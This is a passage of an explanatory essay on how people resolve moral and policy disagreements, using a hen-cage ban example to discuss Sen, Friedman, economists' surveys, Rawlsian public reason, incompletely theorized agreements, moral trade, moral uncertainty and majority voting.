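More people are open to persuasion when the facts are less certain. If the cost to people could be from 8 to 12 million, the upper threshold becomes 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 and the lower one 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. Before Nora and Paul pay for research, they could work out how many voters have weights between 0.2 and 0.6.

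In *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion* (Gert, 2010), the philosopher Bernard Gert applies similar reasoning to speed limits. He asks how many deaths must be prevented to justify taking away millions of people's freedom to drive 10 kilometres per hour faster. If each increase of that size killed 10,000 more people a year, he thinks all informed and rational people would choose the lowest limit. If it killed far fewer, they could disagree, because they rank lives and freedom differently. And if the highest limit caused the fewest accidents, they would all choose it, since it would sacrifice neither lives nor freedom. So facts can settle a dispute between people who weigh lives and freedom quite differently, if those facts favour one option strongly enough.

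### Asking what would change a verdict

Few people could say how much weight they give to a hen. A simpler test is to ask whether any plausible fact would change a person's verdict. If Paul says he would support the ban if he knew that barns halved the number of broken bones, it is worth finding out whether they do. If he says that no discovery about hens would change his mind, he and Nora should talk about his moral premises instead.

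The economist Amartya Sen proposed a stricter version of this test in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967). As Putnam (2004) explains in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Sen called a value judgment basic for a person if she would keep it whatever she came to believe about the facts. Someone might say that a country is better off whenever its national income rises. Sen would ask whether she would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. If not, her judgment is not basic and depends on some further value.

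Sen was replying to the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought that argument can help when people disagree about means, but that a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine". Robbins's example was whether it is moral to charge interest on loans. Sen asked how Robbins could know that everyone's view of interest was basic. A person can show that a judgment isn't basic by naming one fact that would change it, but she can't show that it is basic, because nobody has considered every fact that might turn out to be true. Hitchcock made much the same point about deep disagreement.

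Sen's test considers any conceivable fact, however unlikely, so it is less useful for deciding what to investigate. With a weight of 0.1, Paul would support the ban if hens gained 100 million units, so his opposition isn't basic in Sen's sense. But if every serious estimate lies between 20 and 40 million, no likely discovery about how much hens gain will change his mind. Nora should still ask about other facts, because even if Paul gave hens no weight at all, he would support the ban if caged flocks turned out to spread a disease that killed people.

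### Do people disagree about consequences or about values?

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman claimed that "disinterested citizens" in the Western world of his day, especially in the United States, disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different consequences. He thought that economics could in principle correct these predictions, and that differences in basic values, "differences about which men can ultimately only fight", mattered much less. Conjectures and Refutations' *Milton Friedman's Methodology Essay* (2020) quotes the passage at length.

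Friedman's example was the minimum wage. He wrote that both sides want everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. He accepted that people who agreed about the economic effects might still disagree about the political or social ones. Conjectures and Refutations objects that people's values differ more than Friedman thought, and that people can reason about values because values are connected to other beliefs.

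Gert, who sat on a hospital ethics committee for many years, likewise writes that members of such committees know that almost all their disagreements about what to do come from disagreements about the facts, including how a patient's illness is likely to develop. Once they agree on the facts, the controversy generally ends. This is his impression from experience, and he gives no count of cases. But we would expect the same result wherever everyone wants to help the same patient and the prognosis can change which treatment would help.

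Friedman's claim is easier to test, because researchers can ask the same people about facts, values and policies. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) did this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*. In 1996 they surveyed specialists at 40 leading American research universities, and 65 labour economists and 69 public economists (who study taxes and public spending) replied. The economists rated policy proposals from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor" and estimated relevant quantities, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. They also answered four questions about values, including how to weigh efficiency against equality.

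The economists' policy views were much more closely related to their values than to their estimates. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the typical correlation between values and policy views was 0.53 for labour economists and 0.35 for public economists. The typical correlation between estimates and policy views was only 0.18 and 0.13, respectively. The next table shows the share of the variation in support for five proposals that the economists' answers could explain.

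| Proposal | Values alone | Estimates alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 3% | 51% |
| End affirmative action | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Fund schools from state instead of local taxes | 11% | 24% | 27% |
| Require people to save for retirement in individual accounts | 2% | 9% | 10% |

Friedman's claim did worst on his own example, the minimum wage. Economists' estimates of how many teenage jobs an increase would destroy barely helped predict whether they supported it. For school funding, however, their estimates of the effect on pupils' test scores mattered more than their values. Fuchs and colleagues also mention a different result for the minimum wage from a 1996 study by Robert Whaples, in which labour economists who expected larger job losses were less likely to support an increase.

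The hen example gives one of three reasons not to conclude that the economists ignored the facts. If half the voters give hens a weight of 0.1 and half give them 0.6, estimates between 20 and 40 million will not predict anyone's vote, even though every voter has done the sum correctly and would vote differently if the estimates were extreme enough. The middle half of the labour economists thought that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment by between 0 and 3 per cent. Perhaps few of them had values that made the difference between 0 and 3 per cent decisive.

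Another reason is that the values questions may not have measured moral premises. One question, about increasing income redistribution, was close to a policy question. An economist might oppose redistribution because she thinks it does great damage to the economy, and her answer would then reflect a factual belief. Fuchs and colleagues doubt that the answers merely summarise policy views, because the economists' views on different policies were less closely related to each other than to their values. But they admit they can't easily test this.

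The survey also covered only a few facts. Someone can oppose a tax because she expects the government to waste the money, and a question about how taxes affect work wouldn't reveal that. In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2020) asked members of the public about their reasoning in more detail. Democrats and Republicans differed on taxes because they had different standards of fairness and different views of the government, not because they had different beliefs about how much taxes damage the economy. In the published version (2021), support for income and estate taxes again correlated most strongly with what Stantcheva calls social preferences.

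These results count against Friedman if all factual disagreement is about economic efficiency, but a view of the government is partly a prediction about what officials will do with the money. Friedman set political consequences aside as a possible source of remaining disagreement, and they may matter more than the economic consequences he emphasised.

### Correcting people's facts

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether people would change their minds about a policy if they learned that they had a fact wrong, because researchers can give the facts to some people and not to others. For *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) ran a series of these experiments online with about 10,000 Americans.

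In the main experiment, half of about 4,000 people could enter their household income and see where it placed them among all Americans. They also saw what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. They then learned that high top tax rates had not historically gone with slow growth, and how few people leave estates large enough to be taxed.

The information raised the share of people who called inequality a "very serious problem" by more than 35 per cent, an increase equal to about a third of the gap between liberals and conservatives on the question. Support for higher top tax rates, a higher minimum wage and food stamps rose only slightly, often by so little that chance could explain it.

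The estate tax was the exception. People had greatly overestimated how many estates paid it, and correcting this more than doubled support for increasing the tax. The effect was almost unchanged when Kuziemko and colleagues surveyed people again a month later. The correction seems to have worked because people's opposition depended on that mistaken belief.

To support a higher income tax because of inequality, a person must also believe that the government would use the money to reduce inequality. Most of the participants had little faith that it would. About 89 per cent agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors, and learning about inequality lowered participants' trust in government further. In a follow-up, Kuziemko and colleagues deliberately lowered some people's trust by asking them about topics such as lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout.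 These people were no less worried about poverty, but their support fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum wage, which doesn't require the government to hand out money.

Two other follow-ups support the same conclusion. An appeal meant to evoke sympathy for families at the poverty line made people more concerned about poverty but barely changed their policy views. When people also saw what the minimum wage and food stamps provide for such families, support rose for the minimum wage and for most of the anti-poverty programmes. They apparently needed information about the policies as well as the problem.

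The small effects in the main experiment are weak evidence that people's moral premises kept their policy views from changing. An argument for a policy usually has several factual premises, and correcting someone's belief about one won't change their view of the policy if they still doubt another. If Nora convinces Paul that hens suffer in cages, he may still oppose the ban because he expects shops to replace local eggs with imported ones from caged hens. She would be wrong to infer that he doesn't care about hens.

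Kuziemko and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments. In 2011 John Sides also found that people turned against repealing the estate tax when they learned how few pay it. Guillermo Cruces, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Martin Tetaz told poor people where they stood in the income distribution, which was usually lower than they had thought. These people became more supportive of anti-poverty policies, but they may have realised that they stood to benefit, which would be a change in how they saw their own interests. James Kuklinski and colleagues corrected people's wildly mistaken beliefs about who receives welfare and how much it costs, but their views on welfare did not change.

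### When the parts are hard to separate

People may let their values shape what they accept as true, although writing an argument in four parts assumes that they settle the facts first. If Paul already opposes the ban, he may find reasons to prefer the estimate of 20 million. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) reviews psychologists' studies of this habit in researchers as well as the public. The survey of economists shows a trace of it, since their values were weakly correlated with their estimates of supposedly neutral quantities (0.18 among labour economists and 0.15 among public economists). Fuchs and colleagues point out that the estimates could also influence the values, since someone who learns that redistribution is costly may come to value it less.

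Nora and Paul can make this harder to do. Before a trial begins, they can agree on how to run it and write down what each would conclude from each possible result. They can also ask experts for a range of estimates with probabilities, and supply the weights themselves. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* argues for such explicit methods on the grounds that people who handle uncertainty informally end up mixing questions of truth with questions of justice, and so waste knowledge and argue needlessly. If Nora and Paul ask an expert only whether a ban is justified, the expert has to choose a weight for hens, and they may never learn what it was.

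Values also affect which facts people look for. According to Putnam, the sociologist Max Weber thought that scientists' values properly guide which questions they ask but must not determine the answers. Douglas notes that people now widely accept a role for values in choosing research projects and in limiting how researchers may treat their subjects. When values guide the choice of questions, the evidence can be lopsided even if every study is honest. If research funders care about egg prices but not about hens, they will learn precisely what a ban costs and have only a vague idea of its benefits. Paul might then dismiss the benefits as speculative, when they are uncertain because nobody has measured them.

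A scientist must also decide how much evidence she needs before announcing that barns prevent injuries, and that may depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. She can avoid most of this difficulty by reporting how confident she is and letting others decide whether that is enough to act on.

Putnam's more basic objection is that many words describe and evaluate at once. To tell courage from rashness, a person needs some grasp of why courage is worth having, so we can't divide "courageous" into a neutral description and a separate expression of approval. "Cruel" and "welfare" work the same way. When Nora says that hens would gain 30 million units of welfare, she has already decided that being able to spread their wings is good for them. She could instead report broken bones and hours spent dust-bathing, but she would still have to decide what to list. Putnam rejects the idea that facts and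 values never overlap, but he accepts that the distinction between them is usable, though fuzzy. Nora and Paul need it only to find out where they disagree. If they both accept a list of injuries and behaviours, it doesn't matter for that purpose that their values helped them choose it.

Finally, the premises someone states may not be the ones that led to her conclusion. When Kuklinski corrected people's mistaken beliefs about welfare, their views on welfare policy stayed the same. They might have cited those beliefs as their reasons, but they probably had other reasons. An honest person can misstate her reasons without noticing. She can also seem to have misstated them when she hasn't, because someone who loses one good argument may really have another.

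Nora can check a stated premise by applying it to a different case. Suppose Paul says he gives hens a weight of 0.1, but he also supports a rule on transporting hens that places a burden of 1 million units on people and spares the hens 4 million. By the principle he accepts, that rule is worthwhile only if a hen unit counts for at least 0.25 of a human unit. There are three possible explanations, and Paul may not know which is right until Nora asks: he gives hens more weight than he says, he has some other reason for supporting the transport rule, or his objection to the cage ban was never about the weight of hens.

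## Making policy when moral premises stay apart

Suppose Nora learns by asking that Paul really does give hens a weight of 0.1, while she gives them 0.6. Both now accept that a ban on cages would spare hens 30 million units of harm and impose 10 million on people. They have no facts left to investigate, but one law will still cover every farm. They might agree on that law if each stopped favouring their own moral premises when choosing it.

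### Citizens who do not favour their own values

Rational people who are also good liberals would have to agree, according to Taylor and Bosworth (2020), in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*. By a good liberal they mean someone who thinks that laws must be fair to people with different values. They extend Aumann's theorem from beliefs to values:

1. People disagree about policy because they have different factual beliefs, interests or values.
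2. A rational person gives evidence no extra weight just because she found it herself. So rational people who know this about each other will not knowingly go on disagreeing about facts.
3. A good liberal gives her own interests and values no extra weight in public decisions just because they are hers.
4. So people who are both rational and liberal, and who have common knowledge that they all are, cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about which policy is best justified.

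The conclusion allows people to keep their own values. A libertarian and a socialist can still believe that different tax policies are morally best. But they should agree on how much redistribution would be a fair compromise, given the values people in their society hold. If they don't, at least one of them is giving their own side extra weight, or suspects the other of doing so.

Step 2 depends on the disputed assumption of a common prior, but step 3 is harder to accept. Nora would say that she gives hens a weight of 0.6 because their pain matters, and that it makes no difference whose opinion this is. Taylor and Bosworth follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that in politics we should treat our convictions merely as things we believe, unless we can justify them from a more impersonal standpoint. As with Elga's Ann and Beth, there may be no such standpoint that both sides accept.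 The rule would also require an opponent of slavery in a slaveholding society to give the slaveholders' values the same weight as her own when considering what the law should be.

Even people who accept step 3 could disagree about how to combine everyone's values. Suppose 52 citizens out of 100 give hens a weight of 0.1 and 48 give them 0.6. If they vote, the ban loses by 52 to 48. If they average their weights, they get 0.34, which makes the hens' gain worth 10.2 million units, and the ban passes. Neither method favours anyone's values because of whose they are, so two impartial people could recommend opposite laws. They would then need a further way to combine their views about which method to use.

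Taylor and Bosworth accept that one can also run their argument backwards. If reasonable people obviously can disagree about policy, the conclusion is false, and the strict demand for impartiality that led to it is mistaken. It must then sometimes be acceptable to favour a value because it is one's own. Bosworth and Taylor (2020) suggest in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?* how this could be rational. When Paul says "I live in Leeds", Nora learns where he lives but gets no reason to think she lives there too. Basic claims about what is good may work the same way, so that hearing another person's claim gives you no reason to change your own. People would still have to agree on facts, such as whether unemployment causes pain.

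On this account, Nora would have to accept that Paul makes no mistake when he says that hens hardly matter. Bosworth and Taylor admit that few people see moral disagreement this way. A Christian normally thinks that a Muslim's basic religious convictions are wrong, rather than right for the Muslim. It seems simpler to reject step 3. Nora can give a moral premise extra weight because she thinks it is true, and still believe that she owes Paul some justification for a law that binds him.

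### Rawls and public reason

John Rawls tried to work out what that justification should be. He thought people with free institutions will always have different religious, philosophical and moral outlooks, even if they are all reasonable. He attributed this to what he called the burdens of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists these burdens, and all of them affect Nora and Paul. The evidence about animal minds is complex and conflicting. They can agree on which considerations matter and still weigh them differently. The word "cruel" has borderline cases. Paul's years among farmers have shaped how he weighs things. There are serious moral considerations on both sides, and no set of institutions has room for every value.

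Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same basic principles of justice for reasons that come from their own outlooks. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because nobody should have to pretend to believe. Rawls thought that when citizens argue about fundamental political questions, they should use public reason, which means giving reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls 1997) gives the example of Servetus, who could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, though nobody could expect him, as a free and equal citizen, to accept Calvin's reasons.

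The duty to use public reason is moral, not legal, and it applies mainly to judges, officials and candidates. Other citizens fulfil it by holding politicians to it. People may bring their religious beliefs into politics, as long as they offer sufficient public reasons in due course. Rawls does not expect public reason to produce agreement on policy, because citizens can weigh shared values such as liberty and equality differently. If they have all used public reason, the majority's law binds those who voted against it.

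Bosworth and Taylor object that the burdens of judgment affect disputes about justice as much as disputes about how to live. If these burdens explain why reasonable people cannot agree about God, they should also explain why reasonable people cannot agree about taxation. Jonathan Quong, a defender of Rawls, answers that people who disagree about justice still share values they can argue from, whereas a Catholic and an atheist may share nothing that would help them decide whether faith is good. His answer seems right about taxation but less convincing about abortion or the treatment of hens, since people can share the values of liberty and equality and still disagree about whose liberty and equality matter.

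Gerald Gaus thought that citizens don't need to share reasons for a law, provided each has a sufficient reason of their own to accept it. Nora might support a cage ban for the hens' sake, a neighbour because God entrusted animals to human care, and a doctor because crowded sheds spread disease. Rawls would not let the neighbour's reason help to justify a law, at least on fundamental questions, but Gaus would, because it justifies the law to the neighbour. Gaus asks what people would accept after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own values, so he includes a much wider range of people than Rawls does, which makes any particular law harder to justify. If Paul reasons well from his own values and still finds the ban worse than having no law on cages, Nora cannot justify it to him, so on Gaus's view cages should stay legal.

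### When the dispute is about who counts

Rawls and Gaus both ask whether a law can be justified to the people it governs, so they first need to know who those people are. Rawls starts from citizens who are free and equal, which few people would object to, but which is a moral premise about who counts. He says that no one could justify slavery by reasons that free and equal citizens might accept. A slaveholder could have agreed and replied that slaves were not citizens. Rawls's argument against slavery depends on the premise that the enslaved are free and equal too, which the slaveholder denied.

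In a footnote about abortion, Rawls named three political values: respect for human life, the continuation of society over generations, and the equality of women. He thought any reasonable balance of these would give women at least a right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. Michael Sandel objected that this leaves out the main question. According to First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason*, Sandel complained that under Rawls's view, Catholics who believe the fetus is a child could say so in church but not in an election campaign or in Congress. Rawls does allow them to say it if they add public reasons, but that is little help to someone whose whole case depends on the fetus being a child.

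Rawls's followers disagree about whether citizens can argue within public reason that a fetus has a full right to life. Jeremy Williams (2016), in *Public Reason and Prenatal Moral Status*, reports that Quong and Stephen Macedo think they can, while Samuel Freeman doubts that anyone could put this argument in acceptable terms. Williams argues that the values all reasonable citizens share require respect only for persons, and that a fetus is not a person in Rawls's political sense. On this view, citizens who keep to public reason can say nothing more about its moral status.

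Jeremy Williams argues that public reason settles the abortion question, although critics had usually concluded that it leaves the question open. If citizens may not appeal to the fetus's moral status, he says, they have nothing to weigh against a woman's interest in controlling her own body, so the law should permit abortion until birth with little or no restriction. Citizens would reach almost the same law if they assumed that a fetus has no moral status. His argument depends on his claim that respect for human life, beyond respect for persons, is not a shared political value. If Rawls was right that it is, citizens can give the fetus some weight, but they will still disagree about how much because their moral premises differ.

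Defenders of public reason have several replies. If shared values support more than one answer, citizens can choose by a fair procedure such as a vote. If shared values support no answer, Micah Schwartzman and Andrew Williams suggest postponing the decision, looking for an accommodation, or even choosing at random. But while legislators postpone a decision on abortion, the existing law stays in force, whether it permits abortion or bans it. The best reply seems to be that public reason is not neutral about who counts, but that no theory of justice can be. But this means telling an opponent of abortion that the law depends on a premise she rejects, which public reason was meant to avoid.

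Hens are not citizens, so nobody has to justify a law to them. Rawls limited public reason to the constitution and matters of basic justice, and let citizens vote on other issues according to their whole moral outlook. By his definition, basic justice covers the rights and resources of citizens, so the ban is one of those other issues, and Nora may vote for it purely for the hens' sake. But if she thinks factory farming is among the worst injustices of her time, she will not accept that it is a lesser question.

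Other philosophers apply the requirement more widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, the usual view is that coercion is what needs justifying. A ban coerces farmers, so on this view Nora must justify it with reasons they could accept. Keeping a hen in a cage coerces no citizen, so Paul need not justify it. Nora could use arguments about human health, but if these failed, the cages would stay, however much the hens suffered. So farmers have an advantage before anyone has argued about what hens are owed.

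### Agreeing on a law but not on its grounds

People can often agree on a law without agreeing on why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people may support a law protecting endangered species because they believe we have duties to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Judges constantly reach such agreements because they have many cases, little time and colleagues with different philosophies. Sunstein thinks agreeing this way also shows respect, because nobody attacks another person's deepest commitments unless the case requires it.

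Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles. Sunstein is more interested in people who disagree about principles but can agree on cases. Abstract agreement is sometimes easy but settles little. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. Sunstein also describes legislators who could agree only that regulation should be "reasonable" or "feasible", and left the meaning of those words to officials who had not taken part in the agreement.

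Nora, who wants less suffering, and Paul, who wants less disease, could agree in Sunstein's way on a limit to how many hens a farmer may keep in one shed. They need to accept the same rule and be willing to leave their reasons aside. But if someone invents a cheap vaccine, Paul loses his reason for the rule and may stop supporting it. A court deciding whether the rule covers quail will also need to know what the rule is for. And the hens get only as much protection as Paul's concern about disease provides. Someone who wants to protect an animal that is useless to people has to find others who care about it for its own sake.

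### Compromise and trade

If no law suits both Nora and Paul, each can accept less than they wanted. Legislators could forbid new cages and let farmers use the old ones until they wear out. Nora would accept some suffering she thinks unjustified, and Paul some costs he thinks pointless. Each must prefer the deal to further conflict and trust the other side to keep it, but they don't need a common moral premise. Taylor and Bosworth argue that mistrust between political parties makes such bargains harder. In 1960, about 5 per cent of Americans in either party said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other. By 2010, 33 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans said they would be.

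A time limit on abortion is also a compromise, but people can disagree about what each side is giving up. Someone who gives an early fetus full moral status will see a twelve-week limit as permission to kill during those twelve weeks. She may vote for it because the alternative is worse, and keep trying to change it. In both compromises, the people who bargain don't bear the whole burden. Nora got half of what she asked for, but that doesn't mean the hens in the old cages get half of what they need.

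People can sometimes do better than splitting the difference, because they care about different things. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, imagines Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and a friend who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. He agrees to stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it, though neither has changed the other's mind.

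Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Rebecca would then see the two planned gifts as equivalent to a single $500 gift to her campaign. She should agree to the trade if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in her campaign.

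Ord thinks trust is the main obstacle. Victoria has to believe her friend really has stopped eating meat, and also that he would not have stopped without the deal. She can partly check the first, but even he may not be sure about the second. People might also start doing things that others consider wrong so that they will be offered something to stop. Ord expects that people would stop making such offers if they thought the offers were doing more harm than good.

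The starting point of a trade is also a problem, because each person compares the deal with what would happen without it. Someone who is already doing what the other thinks wrong therefore has an advantage. Nora has to offer Paul something to give up cages if the law allows them, whereas he has to offer her something to bring them back if the law forbids them. The hens have nothing to offer in either case, and Nora could trade their interests away, for example by dropping her campaign in return for a large gift to the poor. As Ord points out, a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only in the view of the people who make it. The same worry applies to Moorhouse and MacAskill's hope that bargaining might reconcile people with different values, since the result depends on who can bargain and what they already control.

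### Acting under moral uncertainty

Paul might also give hens some weight because he isn't sure that he is right about them. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-six chance that Nora's figure of 0.6 is correct, and that otherwise hens count for nothing. His expected weight is then 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.1. At that weight, the hens' gain from the ban is worth only 3 million units, which is too little for him to support it. But even though he thinks hens probably have no moral status, he would support a rule under which people lost only 1 million units and hens gained 15 million, since he would value the hens' gain at 1.5 million.

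Ord observes that choosing under moral uncertainty resembles moral trade between the views a person finds plausible, except that no default applies if there is no deal. Paul therefore has no reason to favour cages just because they are already legal. The hens' interests can also count without the hens having to bargain, as long as the people deciding think there is some chance that hens matter.

This method requires Paul to think that moral views can be more or less probable, which makes little sense if moral judgments only express attitudes. He must also be able to compare what is at stake on different views. The calculation treats a unit of human welfare as equally important whether or not hens count, but someone who believes that only rational beings matter may value human beings in a way that can't be measured against pain. Ord says there is no clear way to make such comparisons between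 moral theories. Very small probabilities are also a problem. If Paul thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that each of trillions of insects matters as much as a person, the insects' interests could outweigh everything else he cares about. If he ignores all small probabilities to avoid this, he will also ignore beings whose claims merely seem unlikely to him.

Nora and Paul can both follow this method and still vote differently, because they assign different probabilities to the same moral premises. The method brings their decisions closer only if each thinks the other's premise has a real chance of being true.

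### Majority vote

A vote between two options produces a decision unless there is a tie. The losers have to accept the result, but not the reasons for it. They are more likely to accept the result if they expect to win other votes and think their opponents would also accept defeat. Taylor and Bosworth warn that people become less willing to hand over power when they regard the other side as corrupt or dangerous.

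Votes also count equally however strongly people feel. The 52 citizens who gave hens a weight of 0.1 outvoted the 48 who gave them 0.6, even though the average weight favoured the ban. Legislators can partly correct for this by trading votes. In one of Ord's examples, a small single-issue party supports several of the government's bills in return for the policy it cares about most. A party devoted to animals could win a cage ban this way even if most voters were indifferent to hens, but a party of egg farmers could also trade votes to keep the cages.

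Hens, fetuses and people not yet born have no vote, so they count only as far as voters care about them. A vote cannot neutrally settle who should be allowed to vote, because somebody must first decide who may take part in it. When countries considered giving women the vote, the voters and legislators who decided were usually all men. Women could at least campaign for themselves, which hens cannot do. A parliament could appoint an official to speak for hens, but only after enough of its members had accepted that hens have interests worth representing.
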